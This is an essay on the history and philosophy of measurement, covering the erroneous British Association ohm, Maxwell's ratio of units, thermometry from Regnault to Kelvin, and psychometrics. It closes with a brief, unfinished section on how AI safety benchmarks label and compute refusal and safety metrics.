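In 1868, three years after the British Association's committee began selling its resistance coils, Maxwell used the new unit of resistance to test whether light is an electromagnetic wave. The coils' resistance was more than 1 per cent too low, which introduced an error into his test. Physicists did not establish the size of the coils' error until the early 1880s, and national laboratories did not adopt fully absolute units until 1948.

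### The ratio of two units of charge

Physicists had two ways of measuring electric charge in absolute units. In the electrostatic system, two equal charges *q* at a distance *d* repel each other with a force of *q*²/*d*², so charge has the dimensions of distance multiplied by the square root of force. In the electromagnetic system, which starts from the force between two current-carrying wires, current has the dimensions of the square root of force. Charge is current multiplied by time, so in this system it has the dimensions of time multiplied by the square root of force.

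If someone measures the same charge in electrostatic and electromagnetic units and divides the first number by the second, the square root of the force cancels. This leaves a distance divided by a time, which is a velocity, *v*. Expressing *v* in feet instead of metres changes the number but not the speed.

A thought experiment gives this speed, *v*, a physical meaning. Two long parallel threads a distance *d* apart, each with an electrostatic charge λ per unit length, repel each other with a force of 2λ²/*d* per unit length. If both threads move lengthwise in the same direction at speed *u*, each is also a current of λ*u*/*v* in electromagnetic units, and the two currents attract each other with a force of 2(λ*u*/*v*)²/*d* per unit length. The attraction balances the repulsion when *u* = *v*.

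Rudolf Kohlrausch and Wilhelm Weber announced the first measurement of *v* in 1856. *Electrodynamic Measurements in Particular Attributing Mechanical Units to Measures of Current Intensity* (1857) describes how they split a stored charge into two parts and measured each in a different system of units. They charged a Leyden jar, a glass jar with metal coatings, and touched it with a large ball, which took about 3.3 units of charge for every 100 that stayed in the jar. They then discharged the jar through a galvanometer, and the kick of the needle gave the jar's charge in electromagnetic units. The ball passed some of its charge to a smaller ball in a torsion balance, which measures the repulsion between charged balls by the twist of a wire. This gave the ball's charge in electrostatic units. They thought their result, 310,740,000 metres per second, was accurate to 1 or 2 per cent.

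Weber wanted the ratio for his theory, in which the force between two charges depends on how fast they move relative to each other. Maxwell used it for a rival theory, published in 1865 in *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field*, in which electric and magnetic disturbances spread through a medium at the speed *v*. Hippolyte Fizeau had measured the speed of light as 314,858,000 metres per second, only 1.3 per cent more than Kohlrausch and Weber's ratio, and Maxwell concluded that light was such a disturbance.

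Maxwell had his theory and a first numerical test of it before he measured *v* in ohms. That test relied on Kohlrausch and Weber's measurement, which had not used the committee's coil. This counts against the strong version of the precondition claim if "agreement" means a shared standard. Maxwell did need clear definitions of the two units of charge, because without them he would have had no ratio to compare with the speed of light. He and Weber had to agree on which quantities they were measuring, but not on how electricity works. The theory still had some connection to the committee's work, because Maxwell was spinning the coil at King's College in the years just before he published.

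### A speed measured in ohms

The match between the ratio and the speed of light was less secure than it looked in 1865. Léon Foucault had measured the speed of light as 298,000,000 metres per second in 1862, about 4 per cent below Kohlrausch and Weber's ratio. Maxwell decided to measure the ratio himself and described his method in *On a Method of Making a Direct Comparison of Electrostatic with Electromagnetic Force* (1868).

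Maxwell balanced an electric attraction against a magnetic repulsion. Two metal discs faced each other, and a battery of 2,600 cells charged them so that they attracted each other. Each disc had a coil of wire behind it, and a second battery sent current through the two coils in opposite directions, so that they repelled each other. One disc hung on a torsion balance. Maxwell watched it through a microscope and adjusted the position of the other disc until the hanging disc did not move when both batteries were switched on together.

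Let E be the electromotive force between the discs, *a* the radius of the hanging disc, *b* the distance between the discs and *i* the current in the coils, with E and *i* both in electromagnetic units. The repulsion is K*i*², where K is a pure number that depends on the turns of wire and on the ratio of the coils' radius to their distance apart. At balance

E²*a*²/8*v*²*b*² = K*i*²

and so

*v* = (E/*i*) × (*a*/*b*)/√(8K)

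An electromotive force divided by a current is a resistance, and everything else on the right side of the equation is a pure number, so the experiment gives *v* as a resistance. To find E/*i*, Maxwell's colleague Charles Hockin used a galvanometer to compare *i* with the small current that the large battery drove through a resistance of 1,102,000 British Association units. In one run E/*i* was about 9,640 units, and dividing this by the geometric factor of about 335 gives a *v* of 28.76 units.

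Maxwell kept twelve runs, which ranged from 28.43 to 29.47 units and averaged 28.798. He rejected five others, which averaged 27.39, because he had kept his hand on the adjusting screw and leaking electricity had pulled the disc. He made that decision before anyone had calculated the results, so he could not have picked the runs that suited his theory.

The committee had intended each unit to be 10⁷ metres per second, and on that basis 28.798 units is 288,000,000 metres per second. Maxwell warned that any correction to the British Association unit "must be also applied to the velocity here determined". His value and the earlier ones were:

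| Quantity | Measured by | Metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | Fizeau, 1849 | 314,858,000 |
| Ratio of the units | Kohlrausch and Weber, 1856 | 310,740,000 |
| Speed of light | Foucault, 1862 | 298,000,000 |
| Ratio of the units | Maxwell, 1868 | 288,000,000 |

The two values of the ratio differed by nearly 8 per cent. Maxwell suspected that the Leyden jar had made Kohlrausch and Weber's figure too high, because glass absorbs some charge and releases it later. Two unrelated speeds would be unlikely to both fall near 300 million metres per second, so the measurements supported the theory, although they were too rough to show that the speeds were equal.

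### Finding the error

The first sign that the coil was wrong came from experiments on heat. James Joule had stirred a liquid to measure how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces. He then repeated the measurement with electric currents, using *i*²R to calculate the work. The two results agreed only if the British Association unit was about 1.2 per cent smaller than the committee had intended. Maxwell mentioned this discrepancy in 1868. It could arise only because the unit was meant to fit the unit of energy; a unit defined as the resistance of a particular coil would have been correct by definition.

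Direct measurements of the unit disagreed. In 1870 Friedrich Kohlrausch, Rudolf's son, found it nearly 2 per cent too large. Ludvig Lorenz, in Denmark, found it about 2 per cent too small. In *Research on the Absolute Unit of Electrical Resistance* (1878), Rowland called a gap of 4 per cent strange for experiments that could be so exact. Working in the back room of a small house near Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, he reversed the current in one coil and measured the pulse of current this induced in another. He found the unit about 0.9 per cent too small.

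Rowland also tried to explain the other results. Kohlrausch had turned a large coil in the Earth's magnetic field, and his answer depended on the fourth power of the coil's radius. The wire was so thick that nobody could say exactly where to measure the radius, and a difference of half a millimetre changed the answer by 1.4 per cent. Weber had wound that coil years before and used it for his own determination in 1862. Rowland pointed out that only this coil and method had made the ohm come out too large, so the two results supported each other less than they seemed to.

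Rowland was just as critical of the committee, whose results had changed with the direction in which the coil turned. Jenkin had blamed a twist in the silk fibre that held the magnet, but Rowland calculated that the twist would have had to turn the magnet about 12° away from north in an ordinary run, which the observers could hardly have missed. He suspected electric currents in the metal frame, whose effect would grow with speed. When he used the committee's figures to estimate its result at very low speed, the unit came out at 0.993 of its intended value. He admitted that the estimate was uncertain, and he regretted that the committee had never published the details of its experiments.

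Nobody had repeated the committee's own method. Lord Rayleigh, Maxwell's successor at Cambridge, had the original apparatus and the standard coils in his laboratory, and in June 1880 he decided to repeat it. Rayleigh (1900), in *Scientific Papers*, recalled that the ohm was uncertain by 4 per cent at the time. He replaced the hand-driven gearing with a water motor, fed from a small cistern at the top of the building to keep the pressure constant. He also checked the theory. At the committee's highest speeds, the correction for self-induction was about 8 per cent, so a 10 per cent error in it would change the result by 0.8 per cent. Rayleigh found that the committee had also left out some small terms that were not quite negligible.

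By 1882 two sets of experiments had led Rayleigh to a value of 0.9865, which made the unit 1.35 per cent too small. The following year he and Eleanor Sidgwick tested it by a method that Lorenz had devised. A metal disc spins *n* times a second close to a coil that carries a current *i*, which produces an electromotive force of *nMi* between the disc's centre and its rim. *M* depends only on the dimensions of the disc and coil. The same current passes through the resistance R, and the experimenter adjusts the speed until *nMi* balances the voltage across it, *i*R. Then

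R = *nM*

The current is steady, so self-induction does not affect the measurement, and the method does not use a magnet on a silk fibre. They again found the unit more than 1 per cent too small. The agreement between the two methods was much better evidence than the close match between the committee's results of 1863 and 1864, because an error in one method was unlikely to affect the other in the same way.

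### Correcting results that share an error

Anyone who had measured a resistance with an accurate copy of the committee's coil could now multiply the result by 0.9865 to convert it to true ohms. A submarine cable measured at 10 units per mile had a resistance of 9.865 true ohms per mile, and it did not need to be measured again. The ratio between two cables' resistances stayed the same.

Maxwell's ratio can be corrected just as easily, by multiplying 28.798 units by 0.9865. The result is a speed of about 284,000,000 metres per second, 4.7 per cent below Foucault's speed of light, compared with 3.4 per cent before the correction. Rowland had already noticed that his own, smaller correction moved the ratio further from the value Maxwell's theory required. The coil's error had made the theory look slightly better than the experiment justified, and most of the gap must have come from other faults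 in the measurements. Rowland thought experiments on the ratio were not yet accurate enough to count heavily against the theory.

Physicists could not correct results so easily when the experimenter had left no good standard behind. Gustav Kirchhoff had measured a copper wire in absolute units in 1849, but Rowland thought the work had only historical value because Kirchhoff had not kept an exact record of it in a standard resistance. Weber did better in 1862 by expressing his result in Siemens's mercury unit, but the early Siemens standards differed by 1 or 2 per cent, so in 1878 Rowland could not tell exactly what Weber had found. Kirchhoff and Weber may have measured more accurately than the committee, but the committee's results were more useful because other people had the same coil.

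Rayleigh and Sidgwick wrote in *On the specific resistance of mercury* that it was "not desirable that the B. A. unit should fall into disuse" while experimenters still disagreed about its true value. A laboratory that adopted each new value would have had to keep changing its records, and laboratories that trusted different experimenters would have recorded different values for the same resistance.

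An error in a shared standard is also hard to detect. Electricians could have compared copies of the coil with one another for decades and found nothing wrong, since the resistance of every copy was too low by the same amount. Joule, Rowland and Rayleigh found the error by comparing the coil with something other than its copies.

This favours the mild version of the precondition claim. The coil helped people combine their results even though its resistance differed from the unit it was meant to represent. They had to agree that they were measuring resistance and use matching copies, but they did not have to settle the true value first.

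### The Paris congress of 1881

The committee's unit was far from universal. In 1880 a writer in a French electrical journal counted fifteen units of resistance in use, seven or eight of electromotive force, and five or six of current. The French government invited scientists and official delegates to an electrical congress in Paris in autumn 1881, held alongside an international exhibition of electricity. More than 200 people took part, including Thomson, Rayleigh, Werner Siemens and Clausius, the physicist whose work on gases Cannizzaro had cited.

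The delegates, who bargained partly in private meetings, combined the British unit with the German standard. They defined the ohm as an absolute unit of the size the British committee had intended. Laboratories would realise it with a column of mercury one square millimetre in cross-section, as Siemens had proposed, and an international commission would make new measurements to find the right length. Siemens had objected twenty years earlier that an absolute unit would change with every improved measurement. Under the compromise, improved measurements could change the length of the column but not the definition of the ohm.

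The congress also separated two meanings of "ohm". Electricians had used the word both for the absolute unit, 10⁷ metres per second, and for the resistance of the committee's coil, and Rayleigh was finding that the two differed. After the congress, "ohm" meant only the absolute unit. Rayleigh had put "ohm" in the title of his 1881 paper, but he called its successor *Experiments to Determine the Value of the British Association Unit of Resistance* (1882) to follow the new usage.

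In 1884 the commission settled on a column of 106 centimetres. Electricians called this the "legal ohm", although, as Silsbee (1949) notes in *Establishment and Maintenance of the Electrical Units*, no government ever made it legal. Better measurements soon showed that 106.3 centimetres was closer. In modern values the successive units compare as follows:

| Unit | Mercury column with the same resistance | Size in absolute ohms |
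|---|---|---|
| Siemens, 1860 | 100 cm | 0.941 |
| British Association, 1864 | about 104.8 cm | 0.987 |
| "Legal ohm", 1884 | 106 cm | 0.998 |
| International ohm, 1893 | 106.3 cm | 1.0005 |

### Chicago, London and the return to absolute units

Electric lighting and power increased the demand for electrical measurements in the 1880s. Telegraph engineers had mainly needed to measure resistance, but power stations and makers of electrical machinery also had to measure current and voltage. There were no national standards laboratories to help them, so they wanted standards they could build themselves from written instructions.

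In 1893 the delegates to the Chicago congress approved the ohm as the resistance of the 106.3-centimetre column of mercury, and the ampere as the current that deposits 1.118 milligrams of silver a second from a solution of silver nitrate. They based the volt on the Clark cell, a standard battery, which they took to give 1.434 volts at 15 °C. The United States Congress wrote the units into law in July 1894.

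The delegates had specified one standard too many. By Ohm's law, one volt drives one ampere through one ohm, so any two of the definitions determine the third. Because the ampere was defined with silver nitrate, the ohm with mercury and the volt with the Clark cell, driving one ampere through one ohm might take slightly more or less than one volt. Ohm's law would then need an extra coefficient, which experimenters would have to measure. Germany, Britain and the United States had all opened national laboratories by 1901, and their staff could soon measure the mismatch.

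At a conference in London in 1908, delegates kept the ohm and the ampere as the primary units and derived the volt from them. Nearly everyone had agreed on the ohm, but Silsbee describes the argument over whether to pair it with the ampere or the volt as "violent". Supporters of the ampere thought the silver method was simple. Their opponents preferred the volt because laboratories would have to use standard cells to preserve the units in any case. The conference also accepted that there were now two sets of units. The absolute units were exact in theory, while the "international" units, based on mercury and silver, were close enough to the absolute ones for trade and law.

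Written instructions still did not ensure that laboratories got the same results. In 1910 scientists from the national laboratories of Britain, France, Germany and the United States took their coils and cells to Washington and compared them. The British and German ohms differed by only 10 parts in a million, and the committee recommended the mean of the two. The silver method worked less well. Experimenters who wrapped the silver electrode in filter paper got deposits about 150 parts in a million heavier than those who did not, so the group never completed the official instructions. It still assigned common values to the coils and cells, which the delegates took home, and the four countries used those values from 1 January 1911.

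From then on the laboratories preserved the ohm mainly with groups of wire coils. At the National Bureau of Standards in Washington, staff compared the coils at least once a year and assumed that the average of the best group had not changed. If one coil drifted from the rest, they replaced it in the average. This method could not reveal a drift that all the coils shared, so comparisons between countries were still necessary. Those comparisons showed that some national units had at times moved nearly 0.01 per cent from the international mean.

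On 1 January 1948 the laboratories gave up the international units and returned to absolute ones. By then physicists could measure resistance and current in absolute terms accurately enough to check the coils and cells directly. One international ohm was about 1.00049 absolute ohms, so the correction was nearly thirty times smaller than Rayleigh's.

The new factor could also correct old experiments. Rosa and Dorsey, in *A New Determination of the Ratio of the Electromagnetic to the Electrostatic Unit* (1907), had remeasured Maxwell's ratio using pairs of metal spheres, cylinders and plates that stored charge. They found 299,710,000 metres per second and thought this was accurate to one part in 10,000, apart from any error in the international ohm. Their method calculated *v* as the square root of a ratio that contained the resistance, so a small percentage error in the ohm caused about half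 that percentage error in *v*. Increasing their figure by half of 0.049 per cent gives about 299,783,000 metres per second, which is within about 3 parts in 100,000 of the modern speed of light, 299,792,458 metres per second.

Since 2019 the ohm has followed from fixed values of the Planck constant and the charge of the electron, and laboratories can realise it with the quantum Hall effect.

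## Whether measurement can be agreed before there is a theory

The committee that fixed the ohm in the 1860s could use Ohm's law and a theory of induction, and Cannizzaro relied on Avogadro's hypothesis to choose among atomic weights. In both cases, the theory came before the agreed measurement. Thomas Kuhn considered this the normal order and argued in "The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science" (1961) that measuring seldom leads scientists to a theory they did not already have. The makers of early thermometers, by contrast, had several theories of heat and could not agree on any of them.

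### Kuhn on numbers and theories

Kuhn wanted the sciences to become quantitative, but he denied that this could "be effectively sought by measuring". He was opposing a popular view, best known from William Thomson's remark that someone who cannot express a subject in numbers has knowledge "of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*). Callahan (2016) uses Kuhn's line in *Measurement is not the way to make a science quantitative* to criticize surveys that ask people to rate their happiness from 1 to 10.

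Textbooks often print a theory's predictions beside measured values. According to Fisher, in *Kuhn and Measurement*, Kuhn thought that this teaches students how closely the two should be expected to agree, though students may conclude that such measurements produced the theory. In the journals, Kuhn found scientists struggling to bring their numbers into line with a theory they did not doubt. He wrote that they often could not get good numbers until they knew "what numbers they should be making nature yield".

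His example of a pendulum shows why. Newton's theory describes a small heavy bob on a weightless string in empty space. A laboratory pendulum has a bob of some size and a string that stretches, and the air slows it down. An experimenter who ignores these differences will get only rough agreement with the theory. Working out how large each correction should be requires mechanics, and even then the match is never exact. *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, by Bokulich and Bocchi, takes its title from a joke "law" that Kuhn liked from the laboratory, which states that "no experiment gives quite the expected numerical result". Scientists therefore have to judge what counts as reasonable agreement. In Kuhn's day spectroscopists expected the first six or eight digits to match, while people who calculated the brightness of stars were often content with a factor of ten.

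Kuhn thought measurements could count against a theory. If a discrepancy survives every attempt to correct it, scientists start looking for something new, as astronomers did when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, which led them to Neptune. He also wrote that the road from measurement to law "can rarely be traveled", which allows for exceptions such as these two. Gay-Lussac found whole-number ratios between gas volumes before anyone could explain them. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer used published measurements to find a formula for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen, and physicists could not explain it until 1913. But both men worked with volumes and lengths, which people already knew how to measure.

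### The coordination problem

Temperature was harder to measure, for a reason Hasok Chang set out in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A scientist cannot see temperature and so infers it from something visible, such as the length of a column of mercury. This requires a law connecting the two. To discover that law by experiment, the scientist would have to know the temperature at each length, which is what the thermometer was supposed to provide. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination.

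In practice, a maker marked a thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between into equal degrees. Thermometers with different liquids then agreed at both ends and nowhere else. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on Chang's book, includes these readings at the same three temperatures:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 25° | 22° | 5° |
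| 50° | 44° | 26° |
| 75° | 70° | 57° |

Every maker assumed that his own liquid expanded evenly, and at most one of them could be right.

Even the two ends of the temperature scale were hard to fix. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, reports that the Royal Society set up a committee in 1776 because its best thermometers gave boiling points for water that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. The Genevan naturalist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the air. When he then heated the water, it reached 112.2 °C before boiling explosively. Thermometer makers got a steady mark by holding the thermometer in the steam, at a fixed pressure, instead of in the water.

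De Luc also tried to find out which thermometer liquid measured temperature correctly. He reasoned that equal amounts of water at 0° and 100° must produce a mixture at 50°, and that the temperatures of other mixtures could be calculated from their proportions. When the calculated temperature was 40°, mercury read 38.6°, alcohol 33.7° and water 19.2°, so he chose mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton objected in 1808 that the mixtures were of little use until someone settled whether this was true. Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while the theory of the French mineralogist René-Just Haüy implied that they were cooler. Nobody could decide between them without a thermometer they all trusted.

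Some later thinkers tried to remove the problem by definition. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927 that each way of measuring defines its own quantity, so that a ruler and a light signal would measure "length-1" and "length-2". On this view, a mercury and an alcohol thermometer cannot disagree, because they measure different quantities. The physicist Ernst Mach thought that scientists choose which liquid to use, and that no fact makes one choice correct. Tal objects that this ignores the experiments that led people to prefer one instrument to another.

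### Regnault's thermometers

The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault published the most important of these experiments in 1847. He tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, which he called comparability, and did not try to prove that any of them gave the true temperature. According to Chang, the test rests on one assumption, that a real property has a single value in a given situation. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath give different readings, at least one must be wrong, and we can know this without a theory of heat.

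Regnault varied the things that ought not to matter. He put mercury into different kinds of glass, marked each thermometer at 0° and 100°, and heated them well beyond that range:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 150° | 150.40° | 149.80° |
| 250° | 253.00° | 250.05° |
| 350° | 360.50° | 354.00° |

At 350° on the air thermometer, the two mercury thermometers were 6.5° apart. Glass expands too, and different kinds expand by different amounts, so there was no single mercury scale. Regnault then compared two air thermometers, one holding air about a quarter less dense than the other. Up to 340° they never differed by more than 0.3°. He decided to use only air thermometers above 100°.

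The experiment was slightly circular. Some of the air sat in thin tubes outside the heated bulb, and Regnault measured its temperature with a mercury thermometer, the instrument he was about to reject. This did little harm, because the tubes held little air and mercury thermometers agree well at moderate temperatures.

His result had more serious limits. Comparing air thermometers with one another would not have revealed an error they all shared, such as the one later shared by every copy of the British Association's inaccurate ohm. The test might also have failed to decide between two types of thermometer, if each type had given consistent readings but the two had disagreed. Regnault had some reason to worry about this, since a thermometer filled with a sulphurous gas read 317.7° when an air thermometer read 320.7°. Thomson admired the work but wrote in 1848 that the air scale was still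 "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", because it depended on one particular substance.

### How the standard and the theory improved each other

Thomson, who had worked in Regnault's laboratory, wanted a definition that mentioned no substance at all. He found one in the theory of heat engines, which take in heat at a high temperature, turn some of it into work and give out the rest at a lower temperature. In his definition of 1854, the two temperatures of a perfectly reversible engine are in the same ratio as the two amounts of heat:

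T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

Nobody can build a perfectly reversible engine, so Thomson and James Joule had to connect the definition with real instruments indirectly. They pushed gas through a narrow opening. An ideal gas, which would make an exact thermometer, would come out at the same temperature, but real gases usually cool a little. They used the amount of cooling to calculate the air thermometer's error. According to NYU's notes on this part of the book, the air thermometer reads 40.04° at 40° on the absolute scale, counted from the freezing point, and 299.59° at 300°. These errors are small enough that Regnault's choice of the air thermometer was a good one, although he could not have shown this himself.

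Joule and Thomson had measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers, so it may look as if they used the old standard to correct itself. In 1887 Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier dealt with this openly. They wrote the behaviour of a real gas as

*pv* = (1 − φ)RT

where φ is a small correction that depends on pressure and temperature. To estimate φ they pretended that the air thermometer was already right, then used the estimate to recalibrate it, and could repeat the process with the new readings. The numbers show why this works. Near 300° and at ordinary pressure φ is about 0.00013. Putting in a temperature that is wrong by 0.4° changes φ by about 0.2 per cent, and this changes the calculated temperature by less than a thousandth of a degree. The second correction is therefore tiny compared with the first.

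Chang calls this back-and-forth between measure and theory epistemic iteration. "We start from where we stand," he says in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. The method can go wrong when people extend a standard beyond the range in which they have checked it. Johann Gmelin, travelling in Siberia between 1733 and 1743, recorded −120 °F on a thermometer whose mercury had frozen. A century later Claude Pouillet put the freezing point of mercury near −40° with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical instrument. Each of these could be doubted at such temperatures, but they were unlikely to all be wrong by the same amount.

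The history of temperature fits neither the strong version of the precondition claim nor the inverted one very well. Contrary to the inverted version, Regnault reached a usable standard without a theory of heat. The strong version requires measurements to be settled before the theory, but Thomson's theory then changed the standard. Temperature is also a case in which the process succeeded. Chang accepts that the early steps get much of their justification from the later ones, and people only a few steps into such a process have no guarantee that their corrections will keep getting smaller.

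### Models and travelling objects

Metrologists now apply a version of Regnault's test that relies on a great deal of theory. They define the second by the radiation of an undisturbed caesium atom, but the atoms in a real clock are warm and sit in magnetic and gravitational fields. A clock in Boulder, Colorado, about 1,650 metres above sea level, gains nearly six millionths of a second a year on an identical clock at sea level, because gravity affects time. The staff of each laboratory therefore model their clock mathematically, calculate how much each disturbance shifts it, and estimate how wrong the calculation might be. They then check whether the corrected clocks agree within those margins.

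For Tal, this makes the model part of the standard. Two clocks can give different raw readings even when both are working perfectly, and raw readings that agree may do so by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that such accounts require the model to fit what people know about the quantity, and results to agree across different instruments and places. Regnault could meet the second requirement but could do almost nothing to meet the first.

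Joseph O'Connell put more weight on transport, arguing in a 1993 article on the history of metrology that a unit becomes universal because particular objects circulate. On this view, the ohm was the same in Berlin and Washington because people carried coils between them, and it would have diverged if they had stopped. The history of the electrical units supports O'Connell, since laboratories that followed identical written instructions for depositing silver got different results. But circulating a standard does not correct its errors. Sending a mercury thermometer to every laboratory in Europe would have given them all the same scale, including its errors above 100°.

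### Natural selection without a common unit

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) is evidence against the view that unification always needs agreed measurements. Darwin drew on pigeon breeders, geologists who knew the order of the fossils, anatomists who had found similar bones in hands, wings and flippers, and travellers who had noticed that island species resemble those of the nearest mainland. These people shared almost no measurements. Darwin explained their findings by descent from common ancestors and by natural selection, in which organisms produce more young than can survive, the young vary, and those with helpful variations are more likely to live and pass them on.

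Darwin used numbers, but mostly counts, which two people can agree on without a standard. On a small plot of cleared ground, for example, he marked 357 weed seedlings as they came up and found that slugs and other enemies killed 295 of them.

Naturalists could not agree on what a species was. In the most variable groups of British plants, Charles Babington recognised 251 species and George Bentham only 112. Darwin did not wait for botanists to settle this, but used their disagreement as evidence for his theory. If varieties slowly turn into species, experts should keep finding forms that they cannot classify as one or the other.

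The most famous measurement in the debate was misleading. In 1862 Thomson calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that its crust had solidified between 20 and 400 million years ago, and the lower figures left too little time for natural selection. Geologists and physicists agreed on the units of temperature and time, but Thomson's theory of the Earth's interior left out heat from radioactivity and the slow movement of hot rock.

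Most naturalists accepted Darwin's case for common descent within a couple of decades, but many doubted natural selection until the 1920s and 1930s, when Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright combined it mathematically with genetics. Their work needed agreed quantities, such as the frequency of a gene in a population. The case therefore refutes the strong version for common descent, but the later history of natural selection is closer to the mild version.

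### Intelligence tests with a common scale

Many people think measurement is what makes a subject scientific. In *Is Scientific Objectivity Possible Without Measurements?*, Agazzi says he thinks this opinion has given psychology and sociology a kind of inferiority complex, so they introduce some form of measurement in order to be called sciences. Intelligence testing is an example of a scale that was introduced before there was a theory.

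Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published their intelligence test in 1905. Most major intelligence tests now share a scale on which the average of a reference group is set at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15 points. Psychologists still disagree about what the scores measure. Charles Spearman argued in 1904 for a single general ability, Louis Thurstone argued in the 1930s for several separate ones, and others think that different skills look like one ability because developing one helps develop the others.

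Some of the problems are differences of standard, which testers can deal with. Average performance rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, so someone who scores 100 against a reference group from 2000 would score about 106 against one from 1980. Publishers correct for this by testing a new reference group. Regnault's criterion is harder to meet. If two tests correlate at 0.8, which is high, the gap between one person's two scores has a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, and nearly three people in ten will get scores more than ten points apart. Some of this gap is chance, but some may arise because the tests measure different mixtures of abilities.

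Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, makes the more basic objection that scores put people in order but do not show that the step from 100 to 115 is the same amount of anything as the step from 115 to 130. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, he argues that psychologists have never critically tested whether the attributes they study are quantities at all. He calls this a pathology of science because they skipped the test and also ignored the fact that they had skipped it. He also blames the psychologist S. S. Stevens's 1946 definition of measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules. That definition avoids the question, because a ranking meets it as easily as a length does.

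Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that psychometricians, who design and analyse such tests, do check the assumption, because their statistical models can fail. The simplest is the Rasch model, in which *p* is the chance that a person answers an item correctly:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

Suppose one group gets an easy item right 80 per cent of the time and a hard item right 50 per cent of the time. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1. A weaker group gets the easy item right 50 per cent of the time, so its odds on that item are a quarter of the first group's. If ability is the kind of quantity the model assumes, the weaker group's odds on the hard item must also be a quarter of the first group's. That is a success rate of 20 per cent, so a rate of 40 per cent would count against the model.

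Checking whether data fit the Rasch model answers Michell's charge that nobody can point to a test, but the check is easy to pass because designers often respond to a poor fit by dropping the items that caused it. Chemists did something similar when they used Dalton's law to correct their analyses, as Kuhn noted, but they also had gas volumes, specific heats and crystal shapes that could have exposed a mistake. Psychometricians have fewer independent checks. A good fit also doesn't show which ability the items measure. A vocabulary test, for example, might fit the Rasch model very well and mainly measure schooling.

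Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) divide measurement into three tasks: defining the concept, choosing a way to represent it and designing a procedure. Intelligence testers have a common representation and careful procedures, but no agreed concept. Tal doubts that the kind of repeated improvement that refined the thermometer could settle what well-being questionnaires should measure, partly because people's values affect what should count as well-being. The same doubt seems reasonable for intelligence. The common scale has still been useful because researchers can pool scores to predict school results or detect the effects of lead poisoning. They can do this without knowing exactly what the scores measure, as long as they do not treat the prediction as an explanation.

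### Which version survives for units, standards and quantities

The strong version fails for differences of unit, because Regnault's comparisons would have come out the same in Fahrenheit. The mild version is barely interesting here, since a common unit only saves arithmetic and prevents some mistakes. The inverted version isn't needed to explain agreement on units, because people can agree on the size of a degree without any theory.

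The mild version of the claim holds for differences of standard, and how much a common standard helps depends on the size of the mismatch. In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge complained that his colleagues were using inconsistent values for the constants of nature. According to Bokulich and Bocchi, he often had to rework other people's raw data to produce a single list. Three methods of measuring the speed of light gave values from 299,700 to 299,796 kilometres per second, and Birge's corrections raised Rosa and Dorsey's figure from 299,710 to 299,790. Yet physicists had built quantum mechanics in the four years before his complaint, because the values differed by only a few parts in ten thousand, while the rival theories' predictions differed by far more.

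The strong version is still somewhat persuasive when measurements are of different quantities. People cannot use two numbers as evidence for or against the same account until they know that both describe the same property, or how the two properties are related. Calibration cannot establish this. The agreement may come from a theory, as it did for atomic weights and as the inverted version predicts. But it can also begin with a provisional choice like Regnault's, if other kinds of evidence can later correct it.

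## What safety and alignment metrics measure, 2018–2026

Researchers can test AI safety metrics by having different judges score the same answers. Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers in a similar way, heating several in the same bath so that any difference between their readings had to come from the instruments. Studies from 2026 found that changing the judge could move a result by more than 90 percentage points or reverse a ranking of models. However, readers often see only a metric's name, and one name can cover several different measures.

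### One label, several measures

The 195 benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue appeared between 2018 and 2026, 57 of them in 2023. One sheet describes the benchmarks, including their size, languages and licences. A linked sheet gives, for each of their metrics, the exact name, how it is calculated and any departure from the usual definition.

Solanke put only 7 of these benchmarks in the "Popular" tier, meaning that researchers treat them as standard or cite them heavily. The code repositories of 137 benchmarks are stale, as are 96 of the datasets. A stale benchmark may still run, since a fixed list of questions needs less upkeep than most software, but there may be nobody to fix a faulty judge.

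The label "safety score" covers at least three measures. The benchmark NESSiE pairs a task in which a model must withhold a piece of information with one in which it may reveal it. Its Safe Score is the share of cases in which the model withholds what it should, as judged by a keyword search. A model that never answered would get a perfect Safe Score, so NESSiE also reports how often a model gets both tasks in a pair right. This joint score can be much lower than the separate ones. For example, a model that withholds correctly in 80 per cent of pairs and helps correctly in 80 per cent may do both in only 60 per cent. CASTLE, which tests whether a model's answers are safe for the particular student asking, gives equal weight to each part of its safety score. MedSafetyBench uses a weighted score for medical safety.

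Refusal metrics with similar names measure different behaviour. SafetyPrompts reports a refusal rate for harmful requests, where higher is better, while OR-Bench reports an over-refusal rate for harmless requests, where lower is better. A model that refused everything would score 100 per cent on both. T3 reports a "wise refusal rate" for declining to answer when the evidence is uncertain, and MedSafetyBench measures compliance with professional ethics.

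Solanke worked alone, and a second reader might have sorted some metrics differently. The written method for the popularity and complexity tiers comes from an earlier audit of 176 benchmarks, not the full 195. There is no full count of conflicting labels, so the catalogue shows that the problem exists but not what fraction of published comparisons it affects.

### One attempt or fifty

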